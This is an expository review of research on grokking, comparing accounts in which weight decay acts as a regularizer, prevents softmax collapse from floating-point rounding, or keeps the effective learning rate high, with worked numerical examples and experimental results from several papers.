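*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu and colleagues) cites Lyu and colleagues for an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps of gradient descent. The original result is an experiment rather than a general estimate, and it measures time as the sum of the learning rates, not the number of steps. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, using the full training set at every step and dividing the learning rate by the current loss to keep learning from stalling. Training accuracy reached 100%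 early, but test accuracy rose slowly from about 0% to 100% between time 10¹⁰⁰ and time 10^10,000.

The improvement therefore began at roughly 10¹⁰⁰, which would be about 5 × 10¹⁰² steps at the main experiment's constant learning rate of 0.002. The actual run took far fewer steps because its learning rate grew as the loss shrank. With λ = 0.0001 and the constant learning rate, the same kind of network generalized after about 10 million steps. These figures don't apply to Adam.

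This result counts against the claim that weight decay is needed to make training prefer the generalizing solution. The network found that solution without weight decay once a rising learning rate made up for the shrinking gradient. An ordinary run could not have got that far, because softmax collapse in float32 begins at a margin of about 16.6, and by time 10¹⁰⁰ the margins would be around 230.

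Lyu and colleagues also proved how a small weight decay λ affects training in smooth homogeneous networks that start with zero output and very large weights, α times a fixed starting point. Until shortly before time (1/λ) log α, the network fits the data using the features it started with. It can do this without learning new features because, when the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction changes the outputs greatly. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt). Around time (1/λ) log α, they are small enough that fitting the data requires a substantial change in direction, and shortly afterwards the network reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum normalized margin.

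The switch time has the same form as the *Omnigrok* formula, but the explanation differs. Small weights matter here because they force the network to change its features, although a homogeneous network could in principle have done so at any norm. But Xu and colleagues point out that meeting first-order conditions does not guarantee the best margin, so the theorem does not prove that such networks grok in general.

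### With squared loss, weight decay can drive feature learning

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains how weight decay could make a network learn new features after it has fitted the data. The theory covers homogeneous networks trained with squared loss and an L2 penalty. Its main tool is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The response is strong along some patterns of output and weak along others.

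Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero, so the network never quite hits its targets. If the kernel stays fixed, the fraction of the target left unlearned along a pattern with response strength Λ is

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

where D is the power by which the outputs scale with the weights. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 1 keeps an error of 2%, while one with Λ = 0.02 keeps an error of 50%. The network can still give the right answer on every training example, because the correct output only has to be the largest.

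The leftover error means that the loss gradient is not zero, and it goes on changing the kernel. Pracher and colleagues reduce this to one pattern that matters for the task, with target size y:

dΛ/dt = 2λ · (ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

Here a measures how much correcting the error also strengthens the response. If a is positive, a weak response grows until it levels off, and the network generalizes if the response gets strong enough before then. The factor λ in front controls how fast this happens, so the number of steps to generalization is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). Very strong decay keeps Λ too low for generalization or stops the network from fitting the data. Without weight decay, the leftover error would vanish, removing this source of feature learning.

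The leftover error is compatible with norm minimization. In the two-weight model, where D = 2 and Λ is w₁² + w₂², the formula gives an error of about 0.01% at (4, 0.25) and 0.1% near (1, 1). This small error produces the gradient that keeps the weights close to the curve while weight decay moves them along it.

Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Among the networks that grokked, the time to generalization followed the predicted 1/(ηλ) scaling. The same scaling held in a separate set of small transformers, which are not exactly homogeneous. In a network trained modulo 97, wave-like patterns in the kernel kept getting clearer long after the network had fitted most of its training data.

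As Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, the timing is weak evidence for feature learning, because the linear models of Xu and colleagues and of Kim have the same scaling without learning features. Pracher and colleagues also assume that a is positive, and they fitted the theoretical boundaries to the results instead of predicting them from separate measurements. The changes in the kernel are better evidence that features kept developing, though they do not show that the leftover error caused this.

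These squared-loss results show that numerical effects alone cannot explain the role of weight decay in every case of grokking. Squared loss has no softmax, so softmax collapse cannot occur, and scaling the outputs beyond their targets does not reduce the loss. Weight decay still controls when these models generalize, which has been fully proved in the linear cases.

Prieto and colleagues' argument is about cross-entropy, where the theorems of Musat, Boursier and colleagues, and Pracher and colleagues do not apply. Grokking does not always require weight decay under squared loss either. In *Omnigrok*, a network that predicts a property of molecules shows a late, sharp drop in test loss with zero weight decay, although Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay.

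### The smallest norm is not always the best solution

All these theories need a reason why solutions with smaller norms should generalize better. Lyu and colleagues show how much this depends on the task, using a model whose output is the sum of (u_k² − v_k²)x_k over the inputs x_k. Shrinking the weights u and v favours solutions that rely on only a few inputs. When the correct answer depended on 3 inputs out of 100,000, the model first memorized its 256 training examples and later reached 100% test accuracy. When the correct answer depended on many inputs, the model first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but with further training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking.

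The choice of norm also matters. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with far more features than examples, using a family of norms with one adjustable parameter. For every norm in the family, the solution they analyze fits the training data almost perfectly. It recovers the true signal almost exactly when the parameter is on one side of a threshold, but does no better than always predicting zero when it is on the other.

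Varma and colleagues measured the link between small norm and generalization in modular addition, and it holds only above the critical dataset size. Below that size, the same drift towards smaller weights should lead to a solution that memorizes the training data, as in ungrokking.

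## The numerical-stability account: weight decay holds back the logits

Prieto and colleagues argue that the "main roles" of weight decay are "preventing floating point errors and ...". NLM, or naive loss minimization, is their name for lowering the training loss just by scaling up the logits, which doesn't change any predictions. They thus explain why weight decay is needed without giving it any part in choosing between solutions.

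The numerical-stability account combines two claims. The first is that once the logits are large enough, softmax collapse rounds the correct answers' gradients to zero and learning stops, which explains why some models never generalize. The second is that after memorization, the updates mostly scale up the logits. This naive loss minimization explains why generalization comes late, and it eventually leads to softmax collapse. Either claim could be true without the other. With unlimited precision, for example, there would be no softmax collapse, but naive loss minimization could still delay generalization.

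### How rounding erases a gradient

Barron and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, the first of which is correct, and logits of 9, −9 and −9. To prevent overflow, standard code first subtracts the largest logit from all three, leaving 0, −18 and −18. The exponentials are then 1 for the correct answer and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong one. The two wrong terms sum to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and adding that to 1 in float32 gives exactly 1.

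| Quantity | Exact value | Standard float32 code |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the exponentials | 1.00000003 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.00000003 | 0 |
| Gradient on the correct logit | −0.00000003 | 0 |
| Gradient on each wrong logit | 0.000000015 | 0.000000015 |

The wrong answers keep their gradients because the code computes those gradients directly as small numbers, without first adding them to 1. At much larger gaps, around 88 in float32, the terms for the wrong answers become too small to represent, and their gradients vanish too. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) calls this "underflow collapse" and calls the error in the table "absorption collapse". Absorption collapse happens first as the logits grow, and Prieto and colleagues blame it for the failure to grok.

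### Where the precision threshold lies

Float32 keeps 24 binary digits, so the next number it can represent above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. The computer rounds each sum to the nearest number it can represent. Adding anything smaller than half that spacing, 2⁻²⁴, therefore returns 1. The wrong terms together equal e⁻ᵐ, where m is the logit margin, so collapse begins when

e⁻ᵐ < 2⁻²⁴, or m > 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.6

The same calculation gives a threshold for any format:

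| Format | Binary digits kept | Precision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 |

Computers round to the nearest value, so the float32 loss becomes zero at a margin of about 16.6. Some papers put this threshold at 15.9. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the full spacing of 2⁻²³, which gives 23 ln 2 ≈ 15.9. That would be correct if computers dropped the digits that don't fit instead of rounding. Between 15.9 and 16.6, the computed loss is inaccurate but not zero. At a margin of 16.3, it is about 43% too large.

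The papers also use different measures. Liu and colleagues use the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one, while the margin is the correct logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the wrong ones. The two are close in the three-answer example, at 18 and 17.3, but with 112 equal wrong logits, a margin of 16.6 corresponds to a gap of 21.4. The order of addition can matter too. If the code adds the wrong terms one at a time to a total that already includes the 1, each can be lost to rounding even when their sum would have been large enough to change the total.

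### Changing the precision

Prieto and colleagues tested the rounding claim on addition modulo 113, using a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and no weight decay. They varied only the precision of the softmax calculation and measured the share of training examples in softmax collapse at every epoch.

With 60% or 70% of the pairs in the training set, the network started to generalize, then stopped when collapse began. It stopped earlier in float32 than in float64, and in float16 collapse came even earlier and test accuracy was even lower. This is good evidence that rounding can stop generalization. The regularizer accounts don't predict this, because the precision of the softmax doesn't affect which solution needs smaller weights.

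When the network trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy never improved, even in float64. Prieto and colleagues argue that collapse comes sooner on a small training set, in this case before the network has made any progress. But saturation could produce the same result. The exact gradient is about 500 million times smaller at the float64 threshold than at the float32 threshold. Adam can compensate for this only until the gradients fall well below its constant ε, and Prieto and colleagues report that in some runs an ε that was too large stopped grokking before softmax collapse did. The float64 network may therefore have almost stopped learning long before rounding erased anything.

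Softmax collapse also ended generalization when the precision experiment was repeated using ordinary gradient descent, with the learning rate divided by the size of the gradient at each step. The effect therefore does not depend on Adam.

If the logits keep growing, higher precision can only postpone the problem. Van den Beemt and colleagues found that the logits of an image classifier without normalization layers reached the limits of both float32 and float64 within a million updates.

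### What happens after collapse

It isn't obvious that losing the correct class's gradient should stop learning, since the wrong classes keep theirs. Prieto and colleagues tested this by removing the correct-class gradient from a generalizing network, starting at epoch 6,000. Generalization stopped, much as it does in softmax collapse.

The intervention was harsher than real collapse, however. It multiplied the correct logit by zero, which removed that logit's gradient but also changed the gradients of the wrong answers. In the three-answer example, setting the correct logit to 0 instead of 9 would make each wrong answer's gradient about 8,000 times larger than in softmax collapse. The experiment shows that the network needs a signal from the correct answers, but it does not exactly reproduce the rounding error.

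The weights keep moving after real collapse too. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits sum to zero, so the pushes on the wrong answers balance the push on the correct one. Liu and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about the late stage of training, that losing this balance starts a feedback loop. The average weight vector of the output layer drifts away from the average internal feature, which then drifts the other way, and both grow exponentially. Eventually some examples fall back below the precision threshold and their gradients suddenly return. Adam's estimate of recent gradient size is tiny by then, so the optimizer takes a step more than 40 times larger than before, and the loss spikes.

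These spikes are the slingshots described earlier. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the spikes can move a network out of full collapse and so help it generalize without weight decay. So softmax collapse can halt progress on the test data for a long time, but not always permanently.

Weight decay can also reverse softmax collapse. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 200 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights 100 times larger than usual. Nearly all the training examples were in softmax collapse from the beginning, and without weight decay the network stopped improving. With weight decay, the weight norm fell, the share of collapsed examples dropped from 100%, and test accuracy jumped. The *Omnigrok* view would also explain the jump by the falling norm, so this run fits both explanations.

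### StableMax: grokking while the norm rises

To prevent softmax collapse at the 40% setting, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that changes much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

They call the result StableMax. It turns logits of 9, −9 and −9 into 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer gets a probability of 10/10.2, or 98%. The logits would have to reach about 5,800, −5,800 and −5,800 for rounding to erase the wrong answers' terms.

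With StableMax and no weight decay, the two-hidden-layer network grokked modular arithmetic when trained on 40% of the pairs, whereas with ordinary softmax it had stayed at chance. It also grokked sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits in a longer string contain an even or odd number of 1s. The weight norm rose substantially throughout. Grokking therefore does not require a falling norm, which is a serious problem for the idea that a network generalizes only when its norm shrinks into the right range.

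A few frequencies also dominated the output layer's weights, as expected of the rotation algorithm. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence very superficial, but it suggests that a network can learn the algorithm without weight decay.

StableMax weakens saturation as well as removing rounding error, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. In the three-answer example, its gradient on the correct logit is about 0.002, roughly 64,000 times the exact softmax gradient. If a network groks with StableMax, the larger gradient may have mattered as much as the absence of rounding error. Barron and colleagues' repaired cross-entropy is a cleaner test of the rounding claim because it removes the rounding error but leaves saturation in place.

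StableMax also doesn't stop the logits from growing. Barron and colleagues measured final margins in the thousands when they used it with weight decay on addition modulo 31. Average test accuracy in float32 was 96% to 97% with StableMax, compared with at least 99% with the repaired loss. In Prieto and colleagues' tests on larger tasks, StableMax lowered accuracy from 69% to 66% on the ImageNet image collection and from 60% to 52% on a language-modelling task. They designed StableMax to test their hypothesis, and these results give little reason to use it as a general replacement for softmax.

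Other ways of limiting the softmax had mixed results. Replacing the exponential with 1 + x + x²/2 led to grokking, as did adding a penalty on the size of the logits. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only delayed collapse, since training could make them large again. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct answer, prevented collapse but kept the network from generalizing fully.

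### Naive loss minimization and the direction of the weights

The claim about delay relies on the fact that scaling up all the weights of a homogeneous network also scales up its logits. A network is homogeneous, for example, if its layers have no bias terms and use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every weight grows by a factor of c, each layer multiplies its output by a further factor of c, which ReLU preserves, so the logits of a three-layer network grow by a factor of c³.

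Once every training answer is right, moving the weights θ further along their own direction is therefore a form of naive loss minimization. In networks with bias terms or skip connections, scaling all the weights does not exactly scale the logits, but scaling just the last layer still does in all of Prieto and colleagues' models.

They found that after memorization, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean identical directions). In their one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that embed the input symbols and those that produce the logits. Even at 0.9, the part of the update perpendicular to the weights has 44% of the update's length, so the useful part of the signal can still be substantial.

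Growth along the weights does harm indirectly, without cancelling that useful part. It makes the logits larger, which saturates the loss and shrinks the gradient in every direction. Prieto and colleagues add in an appendix that this growth lowers the effective learning rate.

Weight decay subtracts a multiple of θ at every step, so it pulls in exactly the opposite direction to naive loss minimization. We can work out where the two balance for plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty. Suppose every training example has margin m, and the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by g. For a homogeneous network with L layers, the squared norm then changes at a rate proportional to

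L · g · e⁻ᵐ − λ‖θ‖²

The first term comes from the cross-entropy and the second from the penalty. With three layers, 113 answers, λ = 0.0001 and a norm of 30, the two terms are equal at a margin of about 5.9, well below the float32 threshold. With λ = 0, only the first term remains, and it is always positive, so the norm keeps growing.

Prieto and colleagues use this balance to explain why generalization is late even with weight decay. At first, growing the logits lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty, so the network keeps scaling them up. The updates that change predictions take over only once this is no longer true. When they plotted both losses during training, the cross-entropy fell at first while the penalty rose, and later both fell.

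They offer a similar explanation for why Nanda and colleagues didn't get grokking when they penalized the absolute values of the weights. Naive loss minimization enlarges each weight in proportion to its size. The absolute-value penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, so it may be too weak to hold back the large ones.

The account also needs to explain why the network memorizes so easily. Prieto and colleagues attribute this partly to the input format. The usual format gives each number its own input unit, so a pair of numbers takes 226 units. They gave each number a random string of 14 binary digits, which cuts the input to 28 units and makes the pairs harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together without any regularization. This shows that grokking depends on the input format and not just on modular addition, but it doesn't favour their explanation over the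 others. The circuit-efficiency account also predicts that the delay will disappear if memorizing is no longer faster than learning the general rule.

### Removing the growth with ⊥Grad

Prieto and colleagues tested the delay claim with an optimizer called ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"). It removes the part of the gradient g that lies along the weights and keeps the rest:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / ‖θ‖²) θ

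They proved that a small enough step in the remaining direction always lowers the loss, unless nothing remains.

On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with the ⊥Grad version of gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without weight decay and without a long phase of overfitting. On modular addition, ⊥Grad generalized sooner than AdamW did at any tested strength of weight decay, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time. With AdamW, stronger decay shortened the delay before generalization until, at a strength of 8, the network could no longer generalize fully.

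Part of the speed may come from a detail of the code. As Hedges (2025) explains in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, the implementation works on each layer separately and then stretches the remaining gradient back to its original length, a step missing from the published formula. When the cosine similarity is 0.9, stretching makes the useful part about 2.3 times longer. At 0.99, it makes it about seven times longer. ⊥Grad therefore both blocks growth along the weights and speeds up movement in other directions, at least with plain gradient descent. (Adam's own rescaling would undo much of the stretching.)

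Hedges compared the two versions in ten runs of an image classifier and found no significant difference in performance. But the runs were short and used weight decay, so they are weak evidence about training far beyond memorization, where the gradient lies mostly along the weights.

### A fixed norm is also a constraint

It is tempting to conclude from ⊥Grad that regularization has nothing to do with grokking, since the network generalized without any penalty on its weights. That doesn't follow. A step at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm:

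‖θ − ηg⊥‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖g⊥‖²

For example, 400 steps of length 0.01 would raise a norm of 30 by less than 0.001. ⊥Grad therefore approximates minimizing the loss at a fixed norm, and limiting the norm is a standard form of regularization.

In the worked example for the circuit-efficiency account, a logit gap of z required a squared norm of 40z for the memorizing circuit and 10z for the generalizing one. If the squared norm is fixed at 200, the memorizing circuit can reach a gap of only 5, with a cross-entropy of 0.56, while the generalizing circuit can reach a gap of 20, with a cross-entropy of about 0.0000002. Minimizing the training loss then strongly favours the generalizing circuit, even without weight decay. If the norm were not limited, both circuits could bring the loss as close to zero as we like, and this advantage would disappear.

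⊥Grad also resembles weight decay in where training can stop. At the lowest loss for a given norm, the loss gradient lies along the weights. The same is true at a minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty, where the loss gradient equals −λθ. Hedges proves that, for ⊥Grad without the stretching step, the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights shrinks to zero if the loss is sufficiently smooth and the learning rate is small enough. So if this version settles at a point where scaling up the weights would still lower the loss, that point also satisfies the first-order condition for an L2 penalty of some strength. When ⊥Grad treats each layer separately, each layer has its own penalty strength. The stretched version has no such guarantee. Hedges shows that, unless it lands exactly on such a point, it can settle only where the loss gradient vanishes, and suspects that it often never settles.

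Even the speed of ⊥Grad is compatible with the regularizer view, because a fixed norm limits the network from the first step, while weight decay limits it only once the norm is large enough for the penalty to matter.

*Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics* (2026) cites an argument by Franke and colleagues that weight decay is fundamentally a proxy for constraining the norms of a network's parameters. ⊥Grad can also act like a regularizer. In *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, it reduced how much image classifiers fitted deliberately wrong labels, most strongly when the original gradient had a sizeable component along the weights.

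The same ambiguity affects methods that limit the size of a network's activations or weights. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks whose architecture fixes the length of their internal activations and output weights all reached 100% test accuracy, including those with zero weight decay. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026), a penalty on activation size made grokking up to six times faster. Both methods block naive loss minimization, but they also restrict the solutions available to the network.

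A fixed norm is not always enough for grokking. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), runs with a frozen norm did not grok, and their weights changed direction by only about 12°, compared with about 47° at the transition in runs that grokked. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) did report grokking at fixed norms, with longer delays at larger norms. The value at which the norm was fixed could explain the difference. In the two-circuit example, a squared norm of 2,000 would let both circuits bring the loss below 10⁻¹⁹, so the loss would barely favor one over the other.

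### How far StableMax answers the objection

Prieto and colleagues' best reply is the StableMax result. Nothing fixed the norm in those runs, and it rose substantially, but the networks still grokked. If grokking required a limit on the norm, they should have failed to grok. ⊥Grad alone can't separate the two accounts, but together with StableMax it supports the view that weight decay is one of several ways to preserve useful gradients.

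This reply shows that neither weight decay nor a fixed norm is necessary. It doesn't rule out a bias toward efficient solutions, which gradient descent may supply. Prieto and colleagues themselves cite proofs that gradient descent favours larger normalized margins, which can rise even while the norm grows, and they argue that softmax collapse cuts this process short. Their account therefore still relies on gradient descent to move the network from the memorized table to the general rule, while weight decay keeps gradient descent going.

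The account is harder to reconcile with results under squared error, which rules out both softmax collapse and runaway logits. Prieto and colleagues explain that networks with one hidden layer can grok under squared error without regularization because the logits do not run away. But they also found that networks with more hidden layers did not generalize in the same settings, so something other than runaway logits must have prevented it.

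Prieto and colleagues analyze naive loss minimization only for networks that are at least approximately homogeneous, and they leave a formal treatment of bias terms and skip connections to future work. They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why generalization is so sudden, and suggest that the effect of weight decay on the effective learning rate might explain it.

They could not show grokking with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, even though their hypothesis implies that it should eventually happen if softmax collapse is prevented. A different rounding error interfered by erasing small weight updates. Near a weight of 0.1, for instance, float32 values are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so an update smaller than half that leaves the weight unchanged. In a network trained on 30% of the pairs, the share of updates lost this way rose substantially as the gradients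 shrank. Preventing softmax collapse is therefore not enough to keep every optimizer learning.

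## The learning-speed account: weight decay keeps updates large relative to the weights

Lyle and colleagues argue that grokking depends on the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights. This rate falls as the weights grow during training, and weight decay keeps it higher by limiting that growth.

On this account, a network could have modest logits and exact gradients and still change its weights too slowly to generalize before training ends. Weight decay helps by keeping updates large relative to the weights. It doesn't have to favour one solution over another or prevent rounding errors. If this fully explains why weight decay helps, a higher learning rate should be able to replace it.

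The idea comes from earlier work on image classifiers. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that in a network trained without decay, weight growth made the updates ten times smaller relative to the weights over the first 50 epochs. Copying the relative update sizes from a run with decay into a run without it closed almost the entire gap in generalization, and adding decay to only the output layer closed the rest.

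### Deriving the effective learning rate

The argument is exact for a scale-invariant function, one whose output stays the same when we multiply all its weights θ by a positive number c. Differentiating f(cθ) = f(θ) shows that the gradient at cθ is 1/c times the gradient at θ, so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

Only the direction of the weights matters for such a function. Let r be the weight norm and u = θ/r the direction. After a step of gradient descent with learning rate η, dividing the new weights by r gives

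(θ − η∇f(θ))/r = u − (η/r²)∇f(u)

The step therefore turns the weights as far as a step with learning rate η/r² would turn weights of norm 1. One factor of r comes from the smaller gradient and the other from the larger weights. Adam rescales the gradient, which removes the first factor, so its effective learning rate is roughly η/r.

A step of length 0.1, at right angles to weights of norm 10, turns them by 0.57°. If the norm doubles to 20, Adam still takes a step of about 0.1, which turns the weights by only 0.29°. Gradient descent's step shrinks to 0.05, which turns them by 0.14°. Restoring the original rate of turning would require doubling the learning rate for Adam or quadrupling it for gradient descent.

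The gradient of a scale-invariant function is always at right angles to the weights, because moving along them changes nothing. Every step of gradient descent therefore lengthens the weights slightly, and without decay the effective learning rate keeps falling. With decay, growth and shrinkage can balance. A step of length s adds s² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλr², so the two are equal when

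s/r = √(2ηλ)

This ratio is the angle, in radians, that the weights turn at each step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it is about 2.6°. It doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, because if the gradient weakens, decay shrinks the weights until each step turns them as far as before. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) studies this balance.

Many networks in grokking experiments have no normalization layers and are not scale-invariant. With Adam, the angle by which a step turns the weights still scales roughly as η/r, because step length barely depends on gradient size. For gradient descent, the formula can fail badly. In a homogeneous three-layer network, doubling the weights quadruples the gradient of the logits, so each step turns the weights through a larger angle, until saturation shrinks the gradient.

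### Holding the norm steady

Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, about 2,700 pairs, for a million steps. Almost all their networks memorized the training set within about 1,000 steps. (Test accuracy could reach about 20% without any real generalization, because a network that treats x + y and y + x alike gets some test pairs from the training set.)

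They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, first with the weight norm free to vary and then with the weights periodically rescaled to their original norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across random seeds, while the free-norm networks did so only under strong weight decay. In the free-norm runs, the learning rate had a larger effect than weight decay, and raising one could compensate for lowering the other.

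These results show that the norm need not fall below its starting value. They are weaker evidence that step size was the cause. The networks had no normalization layers, so restoring the norm also limited the size of the logits and restricted the available solutions, much as ⊥Grad does. The comparison between learning rate and decay is also confounded, because under decoupled decay a higher learning rate shrinks the weights by a larger fraction per step.

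Another experiment supports the account better. Lyle and colleagues held the weight norm fixed and trained at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. They then raised the learning rate and gradually lowered it again. Raising it to 0.01 changed which hidden units responded to which inputs, and the network generalized. Raising it to 0.001 did neither. Because the norm was fixed, a slow drift towards smaller weights can't explain the timing. But these networks used layer normalization with weight decay on its learned scales, so their internal activations could still shrink.

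Without normalization, relative step size can't explain all of the weight norm's effect on the grokking delay. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that clamping the weight norm at a 53% higher value lengthened the delay about 19-fold, while an eightfold change in learning rate altered the delay only about twofold. If only the ratio of learning rate to weight norm (η/r) mattered, raising the norm by 53% would have had the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a third, and the delay would have grown far less than 19-fold.

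### Why layer normalization blocked grokking

When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to the transformer, the networks with a restored norm failed to generalize at all, so a high effective learning rate was no longer enough.

Layer normalization rescales a vector of activations to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Lyle and colleagues trace the failure to layer normalization's effect on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much information the model takes from each input symbol. Attention computes a score for each symbol by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. At the start of training, layer normalization made the inputs to this calculation much larger than they would have been without it.

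The scores grow with the square of those inputs. If the scores of two symbols differ by 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. With inputs three times as large, the scores differ by 9 and the shares become 99.99% and 0.01%. A network that takes information from only one of two numbers can't add them, and at such extreme shares the gradient does little to correct this.

When the norm is free to change, the network can even out the shares by shrinking its query and key weights. Restoring the norm prevents this. Lyle and colleagues then applied weight decay to the learned scales of the normalization layers, and the networks with restored norms grokked.

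In this case, weight decay helped by making the activations smaller, which changes what the network computes. Larger steps could not have the same effect. This brings the learning-speed account closer to the numerical-stability account, because in both, something must now keep the inputs of a softmax from becoming too large. Here, though, the softmax is inside the attention block, and the problem is saturation rather than rounding.

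Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found the same weak point by varying where they placed layer normalization in a one-layer transformer. Normalizing only the inputs to the queries and keys made the attention shares more uneven, and the network didn't generalize within 10,000 epochs. Normalizing the inputs to the MLP, the block that follows attention, gave the fastest generalization of the placements they compared. Without normalization, the network relied on the size of those MLP inputs to memorize. Training loss rose sharply when they removed the size information during the memorization phase, but this dependence faded as the network grokked.

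*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* tests an even simpler intervention, which forces attention to weight every symbol equally. Transformers with layer normalization then reached 100% test accuracy in all ten runs, without the usual delay. They still used weight decay, so this result is better evidence about the harm done by uneven attention than about whether decay is necessary.

### What weight decay can do to normalized weights

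If a layer's output goes straight into a normalization layer, rescaling its weights doesn't change anything that follows, so weight decay can't shrink the logits through those weights. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives a short proof for gradient flow with an L2 penalty: the loss gradient is at right angles to the weights and decay points straight along them, so decay changes their norm but not their direction. It can therefore affect learning only through the step size.

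Li goes further and argues that this kind of decay becomes useless after memorization because the gradients vanish. That is true only if the gradients are exactly zero. If any gradient remains, shrinking the weights enlarges it in proportion, and the updates eventually start changing the weights' direction again.

Normalized networks are therefore a useful test. If decay on weights followed by normalization still makes a network grok sooner, step size must be the reason. Ordinary transformers aren't a clean test, because the learned scales, the query and key weights and the output layer all come after a normalization layer, and decay on any of them can change the network's outputs. *FixNorm* (2021) also notes that the effective-learning-rate argument does not cover layers without normalization after them, such as the output layer of an image classifier.

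The two kinds of layer also respond differently to the same decay. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank the weights of two normalized layers much more than those of the output layer. When Truong and colleagues trained a transformer with layer normalization on different amounts of data, its total norm at the time of grokking varied by 15% to 17%, but the norm of its output matrix varied by only 3% to 5%. The total norm of such a network mostly measures step size, so we can infer little about the logits from a drop in it.

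Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, came closer to a clean test. They trained 160 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 for up to 50,000 epochs. In some they rescaled the internal activations to length 1, in some they did the same to the output weights for each answer, and in some they did both. They also multiplied the logits by either 1 or 10. The table combines the runs with both multipliers:

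| Activations | Output weights | Grokked with λ = 1 | Grokked with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Free | Length 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Length 1 | Free | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Length 1 | Length 1 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The networks needed weight decay whenever their logits could grow, through either the activations or the output weights. When both had a fixed length, no logit could exceed the multiplier, and decay was almost unnecessary. This favours an explanation based on logit size. If decay mattered mainly through step size, we might expect the networks in the last row to need it too, because their hidden weights could still grow.

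That inference isn't conclusive. Most of the fully bounded networks generalized after about 1,000 epochs, which may be too soon for growing weights to slow learning much. The networks also weren't fully scale-invariant, because each block adds its output to a running total before the rescaling, so decay could still reduce one block's contribution relative to another's.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* separates the effects of step size and weight decay more directly in similar networks. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the networks took an average of 2,400 epochs to grok with weight decay λ = 1 and 2,480 with λ = 0. Raising the learning rate sixfold cut the average to 1,560 epochs with decay and 820 without it. Larger steps made these networks learn faster, and weight decay was not needed to produce those steps.

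### Weight decay as the learning rate of features

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) links weight decay to learning speed in another way. Its theory covers networks with one hidden layer and squared error. The output layer learns first, fitting the training data with the hidden layer's initial random features. The hidden layer can learn better features only from the remaining error.

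As in the later theory of Pracher and colleagues, weight decay keeps this error from vanishing. With decay of strength λ, the signal that reaches the hidden layer settles at a strength proportional to

λ / ((c₁K + λ)(c₂n + λ))

where K is the number of hidden units, n is the number of training examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. For small λ, doubling the decay doubles the signal, so Tian describes weight decay as the learning rate of the feature-learning process. A wider network receives a weaker signal and learns features more slowly.

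Tian also derives which features this signal produces. At first, each hidden unit learns independently by climbing a function that measures how well its output matches the answers. For modular addition with an odd modulus and a squaring activation, every peak of this function is a wave of a single frequency, the building block of the rotation algorithm. These peaks remain when the network trains on a random sample of at least roughly M log M of the M² pairs, where M is the modulus. The training data determine which peaks exist, and weight decay sets how fast the units climb them.

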